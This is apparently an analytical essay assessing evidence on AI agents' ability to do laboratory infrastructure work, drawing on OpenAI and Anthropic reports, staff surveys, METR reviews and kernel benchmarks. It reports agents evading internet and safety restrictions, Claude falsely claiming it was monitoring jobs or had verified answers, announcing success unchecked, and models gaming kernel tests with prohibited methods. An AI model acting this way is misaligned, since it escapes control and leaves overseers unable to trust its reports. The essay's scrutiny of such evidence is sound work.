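Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers give agents the work they expect agents to do, and OpenAI concedes, according to Infobae, that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Researchers who delegate equal numbers of both will see a 50% success rate. If they then replace half of the hard tasks with easy ones, they will see 65% from the same agent. The bias can run the other way if growing trust leads people to delegate harder problems. If researchers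 have given up on using agents for hangs, the success rate doesn't include those tasks.

### A horizon of fifteen minutes

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's September chart as showing that agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and finds that July was much like the whole period. Based on METR's tests and Epoch AI's index of model capability, the expected horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was about four hours.

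OpenAI's post does not state an 80% horizon. Its chart groups tasks into bands of estimated length, so a reader has to interpolate one. The result can be checked roughly against figures OpenAI has published since, assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. If 7 minutes represents the shortest band and 2 hours 50 minutes represents the 2–4 hour band, Naam's 86% success rate for the shortest band and OpenAI's March rate of 23% for the 2–4 hour band give an 80% horizon of 11 minutes. The October rate of 46% for the longer band raises it to 14 minutes. Using 5 or 10 minutes for the shortest band widens the range to 8–19 minutes.

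Naam's figure is therefore about the right order of magnitude, though OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. But the figure depends heavily on the 80% threshold. The same two curves cross 50% at about 48 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Agents that fail one in seven short tasks will have a very short 80% horizon even if they finish nearly half of the tasks that take an afternoon.

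The comparison with benchmarks is less certain than the horizon itself. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam acknowledges in a later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), that a specialist could do the same task up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI engineer 15 minutes might therefore count as two and a half hours on METR's scale. Naam also raises his estimate for OpenAI to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and derives about nine minutes from a similar chart by Google. He argues that the remaining gap, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, is too wide for the difference in expertise to explain.

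The horizon covers everything researchers ask for, so it would be short even if agents were no worse at diagnosing hangs than at other tasks. The success rates do provide a baseline for infrastructure work. Ant Group's engineers needed an average of two hours to three days to diagnose a hang or slowdown by hand. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks in the band at the low end of that range and 35% in the 4–8 hour band. OpenAI's headline figures don't include a rate for the longest tasks in the range. An agent that diagnosed hangs as well as it did other long research tasks would therefore fail more often than not without help. Showing that distributed faults are a special weakness would require a success rate well below these rates.

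### Anthropic's code and sessions

As of May 2026, Claude had written over 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company thinks this is an underestimate, since its method misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. The share of lines is a poor measure of debugging work, because the fix for a hang may be a single line that took three days to find, and it counts the same as any other line.

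The same report includes two smaller results that are closer to operations work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. This was a large repair to a live service, but an error count provides steady feedback that is missing when faults are silent. Anthropic also ran its automated code reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer reads changes before anything runs, and its misses fit the view that reading code is only part of diagnosis.

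To measure success rates, Anthropic sorts sessions by difficulty into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. A separate Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The success rate on open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's example of an open-ended task involves the upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, so the category includes at least some cluster debugging.

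The difference between Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% doesn't show that Claude is twice as good. An open-ended task is one without a clear specification, and it may be short. Anthropic's rule seems stricter about unclear outcomes, because a session has to succeed clearly. But Anthropic doesn't report how often people agree with the Claude judge, how the mix of tasks changed over the six months, or how many of the sessions involved infrastructure. It also warns that changes in workload can temporarily move the rates.

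### The test on sessions that went astray

Anthropic's next-step test is more directly relevant to diagnosis because it concerns what to try when the answer isn't obvious. The company took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

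Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of these 129 moments, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. With a sample this size, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way.

The selection of moments matters far more than the sampling error, because the models' suggestions were compared only with researchers' choices that are known to have been bad. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in those cases.

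Suppose a share d of all decisions are detours, and the rates of 64% and 20% also apply to the rest of the researchers' work. The model then gives the better suggestion in 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d) of cases. Following the model at every step would therefore be worse than following the researcher unless d is above 0.68, meaning that researchers go astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions. A model consulted only after a session has visibly stalled could still be very useful.

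The judge also has evidence of how the researcher's choice turned out, but not the model's suggestion, because nobody carried it out. A plausible suggestion that would have wasted an afternoon can therefore still be rated above the researcher's choice. This is a serious omission for large jobs, where most of the time and resources an idea takes go into running it.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research work on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. Level 4 is "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, with none at level 5.

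Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits the field has no standard method for this and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work is risky. Slack messages may also be a poor record of less visible failures, since people don't necessarily report it when an agent wastes an hour.

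The public accounts of the index give one total for all of Anthropic's AI research and development, with no separate figure for infrastructure or training operations. Readers can infer little about those areas from the total. If running clusters makes up less than a tenth of the work, Claude could contribute almost nothing to it and the company could still report over 90% at level 3 or above. Running clusters could equally be among the areas where Claude leads.

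Outsiders may eventually be able to check these records. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, by Ghaffary for Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own staff. METR has already carried out one investigation with unusual access, which it published in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by noahpinion, quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

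Work can double in speed overall even if agents don't help with a large part of it. If half of the work took as long as before and the other half took no time, the whole would go twice as fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the individual bottlenecks, which is where one would look for problems with clusters.

### What the pauses of 2026 changed

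The records also come from a year in which OpenAI repeatedly restricted its own agents. After it shut down the container service for training on 20 July, computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows inside the hardened environment. For two weeks, OpenAI did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for experiments with Astra, its newest class of model, went to testing safety and security changes. Researchers therefore had fewer ordinary training runs to ask about, which may have slightly reduced traffic in the support channel in late summer.

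On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had about a quarter of the GPUs before the move, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Because researchers carried on with weaker models, a success rate for that month would partly reflect which models they were allowed to use.

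A broader pause followed in late September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI said it would suspend other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The median researcher's daily use of agents still rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, though researchers may again have switched to models outside the pause.

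By 18 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same day as its update on research. thezvi's *AI #196* lists a second new model, Sol 6.2. Some work on the company's top models must have resumed by then. The releases don't show when the pause ended, or whether agents inside OpenAI have regained the access to training clusters they had before July.

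## What laboratory staff report in surveys and interviews

Researchers know which problems they don't give to agents, so their testimony could supply information missing from usage records. Very little of it concerns faults across many accelerators. Anthropic's June 2026 report quotes several unnamed employees on their views as of May. One had personally written no code for about five months. Another thought that people now supply the ideas, while models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. A third described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", but the remark was about losing track of one's own work, not about how well an agent finds faults. None of the quoted employees compares writing kernels with debugging a large job.

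One employee missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run, now that they ask Claude instead. This fits the fall in questions at OpenAI and is weak evidence about hangs for the same reason.

Even fewer staff have commented by name. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2026 that he preferred GPT-5.6 to a human intern for most tasks. This comparison is of little help in judging agents on infrastructure work, because few laboratories would ask an intern to diagnose a stalled training run. In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about automating their work. In a 2025 interview, Nick Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, discussed the hard infrastructure bugs that arise in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 2024 and 2025 interviews predate the models discussed below, so they are not evidence about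 current agents.

The remaining sources are the polls and the system cards. A company publishes a system card with a new model to report its tests of the model's abilities and risks.

### Twice the output, then four times

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, reports a survey of 16 technical staff on how much the model raised their productivity. Answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about a newer model, Mythos Preview. The median estimate was about four times the output they would have had without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

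The February survey and the March poll sampled different groups, so the difference between their results does not show that the benefit doubled in a month or two. For the February survey, Anthropic recruited people from infrastructure and maintenance roles as well as general research channels, because its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users and produced higher estimates. The March poll covered research teams. If agents help less with infrastructure, a group with fewer infrastructure engineers would report a larger benefit even from the same model. A breakdown of the February answers by role would be direct evidence on whether agents struggle with clusters, but Anthropic did not publish one.

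The median respondent reported getting four times as much done. If that is literally true, for the same hours and mix of work, then tasks that agents don't speed up took at most a quarter of that person's time before they used agents. An engineer who had spent half the week on hung jobs could therefore report a fourfold gain only if agents also helped with the hangs. But the poll doesn't show how respondents spent their weeks, and few of them may have looked after clusters.

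Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the definition or their own biases carefully. In the Mythos Preview card, published in April, the company reports that surveyed technical staff put their gain in output at about fourfold (geometric mean), and estimates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two. Ideas still have to be tested at scale, which takes computing power as well as people. The company estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the output gain that staff reported.

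Suppose, as a simple model, that progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power a. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain in output, then 40^a = 2 and a is about 0.19. A fourfold gain in output then speeds progress up by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Anthropic doesn't publish its own calculation, and a single exponent is surely too crude, but the example shows how each person's output can rise a lot while the laboratory's progress rises only modestly.

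In the first weeks after Mythos Preview became available internally, Anthropic staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than claimed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

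### Sixteen answers and a threshold

Anthropic also used the February survey to help decide whether Opus 4.6 needed extra safeguards. Its safety policy at the time called for them once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that were supposed to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's judgement. It asked employees whether better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

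Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five, concluded that they had either been forecasting something different or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported a final count of 0 out of 16.

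METR examined this survey in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Its most damaging observation is that the lowest answer option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, all of them would have chosen that option, and the result would have looked like a unanimous no.

METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result is 15 people who gave a chance below 50% and one missing answer. The 15 were not a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff. Even if they had been, zero positive answers would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 18% of the staff thinking that the model could qualify.

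The survey's wording may also have pushed answers downwards. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Contacting only the people whose answers implied high risk could have the same effect, though METR rated this a minor issue and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

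METR concluded in its 8 May 2026 summary that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall level of risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research. Its criticism of the survey therefore doesn't show that the model was more capable than Anthropic claimed.

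When Anthropic ran a similar survey on Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to with three months of work on its tooling. Anthropic did not follow up on the answers this time. These five respondents made up 28% of the group, compared with 31% in the first answers about Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview scored higher on nearly all the tests that the card compares. With so few respondents, a difference of one or two answers is not meaningful. Respondents may also have raised their standards as the models improved.

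The written comments are more useful than the counts. Respondents said that Opus 4.6 lacked taste in finding simple solutions, missed the consequences of a change when no test covered them, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and had difficulty keeping track of a large codebase. Diagnosis consists mostly of revising a plan, since each result should eliminate some explanations and suggest others. The complaint about large codebases weakens the favourable half of the usual claim, because an agent can answer a question about a few files well and still lose track of the code when a change touches many files.

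Staff again listed week-long ambiguous tasks, taste and understanding the organisation's priorities as weaknesses of Mythos Preview. This time they also named verification, following instructions and judging how strongly to believe a claim. They didn't single out debugging, whether on one accelerator or many.

### What goes wrong in the sessions

Since April, Anthropic has supported its judgements with examples from its own staff's sessions. It wrote in the Mythos Preview card that the model "does not seem close" to being able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. This is a higher bar than the February question set, because the company had since raised the threshold in its policy from replacing an entry-level researcher to replacing its entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress. A model could diagnose every hang in a cluster and still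 not meet the new threshold.

In one example close to the subject of training infrastructure, an employee asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on transferring GPU optimisations to another kind of accelerator. Over 38 turns, the employee caught four independent errors. The model had built the tutorial around an approach that the production models don't use. It had read the kernel's source code but hadn't checked what ran in production. A "triple-check" that the employee requested turned up further mistakes, including a function that doesn't exist and a pipeline schedule diagram with the stages in the wrong order.

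In the same session, the model wrongly reported that a training run had finished. It had mistaken the target number of tokens for the number processed, and it overlooked a training error that was too high for a finished run. The mistake would be easy to correct, but an agent monitoring a job could do real harm by making it. When the user expressed doubt, the model checked again and found its mistake, so it was able to read the metric correctly but had failed to do so the first time.

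Another example is hard to explain by slow feedback. A user asked whether Anthropic's API would reject two consecutive user messages. The model said that the API accepts them and invented a reason for some padding in the code. It then reversed itself, relying on an outdated rule it recalled from memory. When the user asked for a test, two quick requests showed that the API accepts such messages. Slow feedback makes a wrong guess more damaging on a large job, but here the model guessed even though it could have run the same quick test at the start.

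In the remaining example, Mythos Preview had made some performance optimisations and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code, in search of a favourable timing. It noted a stable median of 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds, about two standard deviations faster than usual, as a new best. If timings are normally distributed, roughly one run in 44 would be that fast by chance, so 160 runs would produce three or four. An agent that treats a lucky timing as an improvement might also treat a lucky clean run as proof that it has fixed an intermittent fault.

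Anthropic considers these weaknesses recurring and doesn't think better prompting would generally remove them. Several of its employees have been working on them full time for months. Anthropic didn't run a new survey for Opus 4.8 in May because that model was less capable than Mythos Preview, but the Opus 4.8 card lists five more failures that staff flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions.

In the most relevant case, a user asked Claude to watch a set of proposed code changes and fix any that failed their automatic tests. Claude repeatedly reported that it was watching when the helper agents it had started to do so had already exited, and for a time its checks read the wrong source and missed failures. It wrote itself a rule about this and then broke it several times. More than a thousand turns later, the user asked whether it was really watching, and Claude admitted that it was not.

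Monitoring training runs had the highest success rate, according to OpenAI's classifier. But if a job hangs after the agent watching it has stopped, the agent's own reports would be misleading, and the researcher may not learn of the hang until the timeout expires.

Two other Opus 4.8 examples are relevant to diagnosis. In the first, Claude sent a helper agent to find out which model had produced a set of transcripts. The helper couldn't tell and offered a guess with a warning. Claude dropped the warning and told the user that it had verified the answer itself, but the answer was wrong. A lead agent that split the logs of a large job among helpers would depend on this kind of second-hand report. In the second example, Claude kept returning to a function with a plausible name after the user had explained why that function could not solve the problem.

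A three-day session gives a more favourable impression of infrastructure work. The user wanted Claude to run a scan and check that the resulting bill was correct. Claude got past expired credentials, recurring server errors, broken builds and abandoned scans, but it then announced success without checking the bill, which was the purpose of the work.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because staff flagged the problems they noticed and Anthropic chose examples that supported its conclusion and that it could publish. The June card for Mythos 5 describes six recurring patterns across 886 internal sessions, again including skipping quick checks and stating guesses as facts. It also describes the model bypassing safety restrictions, which gives a laboratory good reason to limit an agent's access to a training cluster. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported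 gains over Opus 4.8 in coding and extended knowledge work, so some of the May complaints may already be out of date.

### How far to trust people's own estimates

METR doubts staff estimates partly because it has compared such estimates with measurements. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had shortened their work by about 20%, but tasks had taken about 19% longer with AI.

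The developers therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported fourfold gain would actually be 2.7-fold, which is still large. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and there is no strong reason to expect the same error from different people using much better models.

METR later tried to repeat the measurement but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. By then, many developers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI, and they withheld those tasks from the experiment. These were likely the tasks where AI helps most, so leaving them out made the measured benefit too small. METR thought developers had probably become faster with AI than a year earlier, but it could no longer measure by how much.

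Questionnaires have further problems. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins by asking for the respondent's name and later asks what percentage of their work involved AI twelve months earlier, in bands of 20 percentage points. Few people can recall that accurately, and employees who have given their names may hesitate to tell the company that its main product is little help.

People may also mean different things by productivity. Suppose an agent takes an hour to build a monitoring page that would have taken an engineer two days, and that nobody would otherwise have thought worth building. The engineer has worked 16 times as fast, but on something of little value. METR's May 2026 survey asks separately about speed and about value to the respondent's team and leadership. Anthropic's March poll tried to exclude such work by asking only about projects that people would have pursued anyway.

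Anthropic had a commercial motive for publishing both the flattering poll and the unflattering examples, though both can be accurate. A company selling a coding agent benefits when its staff report a fourfold gain. When it is deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, it also benefits if the same staff judge that the model falls short, because crossing the threshold brings extra obligations.

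Survey answers also depend on how respondents have used agents. Anthropic acknowledges that heavy users may work on tasks that are unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. An engineer who used an agent to debug a hang in 2025, saw it fail and never tried again would still report in 2026 that agents are bad at debugging hangs. A researcher who uses agents all day for small experiments may never have seen one try to debug a hang. In its May survey, METR asks respondents to give examples of work done without AI and to say how they divide their time between activities and how much they use AI for each. Answers to those questions from the people who run training clusters would be more useful than another estimate of overall output.

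## Tests of kernel writing and code optimisation

A test can isolate one kind of work, whereas staff surveys average over everything a person does in a week. Kernel optimisation is unusually easy to test because a computer can check a kernel's output and speed in seconds, so there are many published scores. Most of those for a single accelerator are favourable to the models.

### How to make a kernel faster

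Optimisation starts with a profile, a record of how long each operation in a program takes. The programmer picks an operation that uses a lot of time and works out what limits its speed. An accelerator fetches numbers from memory, does arithmetic on them and writes the results back. The limit is either moving the data or doing the arithmetic, whichever takes longer.

For example, an array of 500 million two-byte numbers fills 1 GB. One kernel doubles every number, and a second adds one to every result. If the memory moves 3 TB per second, each kernel needs 0.67 milliseconds to read 1 GB and write 1 GB, so the two need 1.33 milliseconds. The arithmetic is a billion operations, which a chip that does 60 trillion per second finishes in less than 0.02 milliseconds. Memory speed is the limit, so faster arithmetic would make almost no difference.

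Fusing the two kernels solves this, because the combined kernel reads each number, doubles it, adds one and writes only the final result. It never writes the intermediate array to memory or reads it back, so traffic falls from 4 GB to 2 GB and the time to 0.67 milliseconds.

Tiling instead reduces traffic by reusing numbers already on the chip. A kernel that multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and fetches each number from memory every time it needs it moves 275 GB, which takes 92 milliseconds at the same memory speed. A tiled kernel copies blocks of 128 by 128 numbers into a small, fast memory on the chip and uses each number 128 times before discarding it. This cuts the traffic to about 2 GB and the time spent on it to 0.7 milliseconds.

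Either change can introduce a mistake, so the programmer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The outputs don't have to match exactly, because adding numbers in a different order rounds them differently. Then the programmer times the new kernel, preferably over many runs. Together AI timed the kernels it presents as its best examples over 100 iterations, after 500 warm-up iterations. If the new version is correct and faster, it becomes the starting point for the next round.

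A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the program. If the two kernels in the example took up 10% of a training step, fusing them would shorten the step by 5%.

### Anthropic's two fixed tasks

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The company's system cards also report a task in which the model optimises a given kernel. The kernel score below for Mythos Preview comes from an outside summary of its card, also titled *Claude Mythos Preview*.

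| Model | Date | Speed-up of training code | Best speed-up of kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3× | not given here |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 252× |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental harness |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 52× | 399× |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the training code four times faster. If the original code took 100 minutes to run, that person would cut it to 25 minutes and Mythos Preview would cut it to about two. Because the task stayed the same, the large improvement over eleven months is hard to attribute to anything but better models and harnesses.

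Anthropic warns that the speedup multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they should not be read as real gains in training speed. According to the February card, the code trains its small model only on ordinary processors (CPUs). A result on this task is therefore evidence about optimising code in general, not about optimising it for accelerators, let alone clusters of them.

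For the kernel task, Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up with about one hour of human work, 200-fold with eight hours and 300-fold with 40 hours. A 200-fold speed-up reduces the running time to 0.5% of the original, and a 300-fold one reduces it to about 0.33%. An engineer might sensibly stop at 200-fold, because 32 more hours of work would save only about 0.17% of the original running time.

Opus 4.6 reached 427 only with the experimental harness. With Anthropic's standard harness, its best result was 190, lower than its predecessor's 252. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the results more than the model was, which is plausible. It also means that a score for the model is incomplete unless the harness is also reported.

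Anthropic also ran 30 trials of each of its automated tests and in most cases reported the highest score rather than a typical one. If a model has a 5% chance of finding an excellent solution in each trial, it has a 79% chance of finding at least one in 30. Running many trials is reasonable for kernels, because timing the results immediately shows which is best. Thirty different diagnoses of a hung job would be much less useful, because checking each one might take another run of the job.

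### A hiring test and its redesigns

Anthropic's estimates compare its models with people who stop after a fixed number of hours. A test the company uses to hire performance engineers gives some idea of what happens when people can keep working. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how successive models forced Anthropic to redesign the test.

Hume, who helps lead the performance optimisation team, wrote a simulator for an imaginary accelerator that resembles a TPU. Candidates received a working but slow program that traverses a tree of data and had four hours to reduce the clock cycles it needed. They could divide the work among several cores, apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or pack several instructions into the same cycle. The first version contained a bug that they had to find before they could start. Anthropic allowed them to use AI tools. More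 than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024.

By May 2025, more than half of the people who took Hume's four-hour test would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, made that the new starting point, and shortened the test to two hours. The second version ran on one core because Claude had already solved the multicore part. It also rewarded clever ideas more than debugging.

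Opus 4.5 reached the passing score of that version in less than an hour. Then it stopped, having concluded, as most human candidates did, that memory speed made further progress impossible. When Hume told it how few cycles were achievable, it thought for a while and found the trick. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude. Hume's hint was valuable because it revealed that a better answer existed. Engineers debugging a cluster usually can't give an agent such a hint, because they don't know the answer either.

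For the next redesign, Hume adapted a difficult problem from his own work, about rearranging data on a TPU without memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 found an approach that Hume hadn't thought of. After he ruled that approach out, the model solved the problem the intended way once it had more time to think. Hume suspects the problem was too well known, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with it and written about it. He then switched to puzzles that use a tiny, unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first of these, and early scores corresponded well to the quality of candidates' past work. However, the new test no longer looks much like the job.

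People with unlimited time still did better than the models. On the second version's scale, where fewer cycles are better, Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session and 1,579 after two hours in a harness that let it use more computing power. After another nine and a half hours it reached 1,487, only 6% lower, although it later reached 1,363 in an improved harness. Hume says the fastest human solution is substantially better than any of these but doesn't give its cycle count. His results stop at Opus 4.5, so newer models may have closed the gap.

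Hume's description of what performance engineers at Anthropic now do is more relevant to large jobs than any of the scores. He writes that the work looks "more like tough debugging, systems design, performance analysis", and that it also includes checking that systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code. This is closer to the common claim about agents than the unnamed employees' remarks are. But he doesn't say how much of the debugging involves many accelerators, or whether engineers tried to give it to Claude first. He says only that such work is hard to test objectively in a short time, which may also explain why the public benchmarks concentrate on optimisation.

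### Public benchmarks and production kernels

In METR's 2024 tests, two models produced a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who attempted the same problem. METR's warning about clear goals and quick feedback applies fully here, since the task was to reduce one number for a single kernel.

Models did worse at first on benchmarks with more varied tasks. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, has 250 tasks, each with a reference version in PyTorch. A model has to write a replacement that gives the same results in less time. The tasks have three levels, which *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026) describes as single operations, sequences of operations that a model could fuse, and complete model architectures. The score, called fast_p, is the share of all tasks for which the new kernel is correct and at least p times as fast as PyTorch. For example, if a model writes correct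 kernels for 60 out of 100 tasks, and 30 of those kernels are at least as fast as PyTorch and 10 are at least twice as fast, its fast_1 is 30% and its fast_2 is 10%.

*KernelBench* found that in early 2025 the best models matched PyTorch in fewer than 20% of cases. Later that year, *MultiKernelBench* extended this kind of test to 285 tasks on chips from NVIDIA, Huawei and Google, since a model that uses NVIDIA's tools well may be much worse with the other companies' tools.

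Meta then reported that KernelEvolve, its system for writing production kernels, produced correct results on all 250 KernelBench tasks. This is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, because a correct kernel can still be slow and KernelEvolve searches through many candidates, whereas a model in a simple test may get one attempt. The result suggests that correctness on KernelBench is no longer much of an obstacle with enough search and automatic checking. Meta also reported speed-ups of up to 17-fold over PyTorch on its own production workloads.

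Google's May 2025 figures for AlphaEvolve show how much a faster kernel can shorten a whole training run. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each version, and builds on those that score best. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster and shortened the training run by 1%. The kernel therefore took up roughly a twentieth of the training time. One per cent of a large training run is still a lot of computing, and Google measured this gain in real use, unlike the multiples from Anthropic's tests.

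Both companies chose which results to publish, so their accounts don't show how often their systems fail to improve a kernel. The failure rate matters less here than it would for debugging, because if a search finds nothing better, the company keeps the old kernel and loses only the resources spent on the search.

### How a kernel test can mislead

A speed-up is worthless if the kernel is wrong, and some correctness tests are easy to pass by accident. For example, the average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5. A kernel that is supposed to compute this average but ignores its input and returns 0.5 will run extremely fast and pass any test with a tolerance of 0.01. A better test includes inputs for which a constant answer is obviously wrong.

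The choice of baseline can inflate a speed-up even when the kernel is correct. KernelBench compares kernels with PyTorch, and *FastKernels* (2026) points out that KernelBench's tasks draw on older neural networks such as AlexNet and VGG. *FastKernels* measures kernels against those that engineers have already optimised in leading inference frameworks. Its tasks build up from single operations to complete models, because a kernel that is fast alone may gain less, or even cause problems, when combined with others.

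In one of Together AI's examples, a generated kernel that combines a matrix multiplication with communication between GPUs took 87.9 microseconds, against 320.6 for the standard version, making it 3.6 times as fast. Both versions were still much slower than the hardware's theoretical minimum of 4.99 microseconds, but the new one removed about three-quarters of the time above that minimum.

Many tests also use fixed input shapes, the dimensions of the arrays that a kernel receives. A model can tune a kernel to those dimensions, and the kernel can then lose its advantage on others. Together AI found that a kernel GPT-5.5 wrote for the Hyena operator, an alternative to the attention mechanism that most language models use, performed worse as the input sequences got longer. To guard against this in AlphaEvolve, Google collected shapes from real users, optimised on half and tested on the other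 half.

Finally, code can earn a high score without doing the work the test's designers intended. Anthropic documented such a case in its November 2025 card for Opus 4.5. Two variants of its kernel task prohibited certain optimisations, but the scoring program did not reject all of them. The harness repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more, and this often led the model to use the prohibited methods. Its scores then reflected both skill and willingness to break the rules. Anthropic dropped both variants and kept the version without those restrictions, which produced the 252-fold result.

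The behaviour continued after the variants were dropped from the published scores. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 still consistently used disallowed solutions in two parts of a kernel test. A Claude-based review of the results caught the problem, whereas people had found it by hand in November. The review also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept revising a working solution until it introduced a bug. A harness that saves the best correct version would preserve the working solution.

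The outside summary of the Mythos Preview card also mentions an exploit that affected timing in the small-model training task. The June report gives the 52-fold speed-up for that task without mentioning the exploit. Anthropic would presumably exclude any runs it knew had used the exploit, but the speed-up would be easier to trust if the company said so next to the figure.

Test designers have responded with stricter checks. *FastKernels* credits an earlier benchmark, robust-kbench, with addressing KernelBench's numerical problems and its openness to cheating. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets models edit only marked parts of a file and rejects any solution that changes anything else. It also hides the expert solutions and the script that builds and runs the code, and it uses random inputs. These measures make cheating harder but can't rule out other loopholes.

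### Kernels that communicate between accelerators

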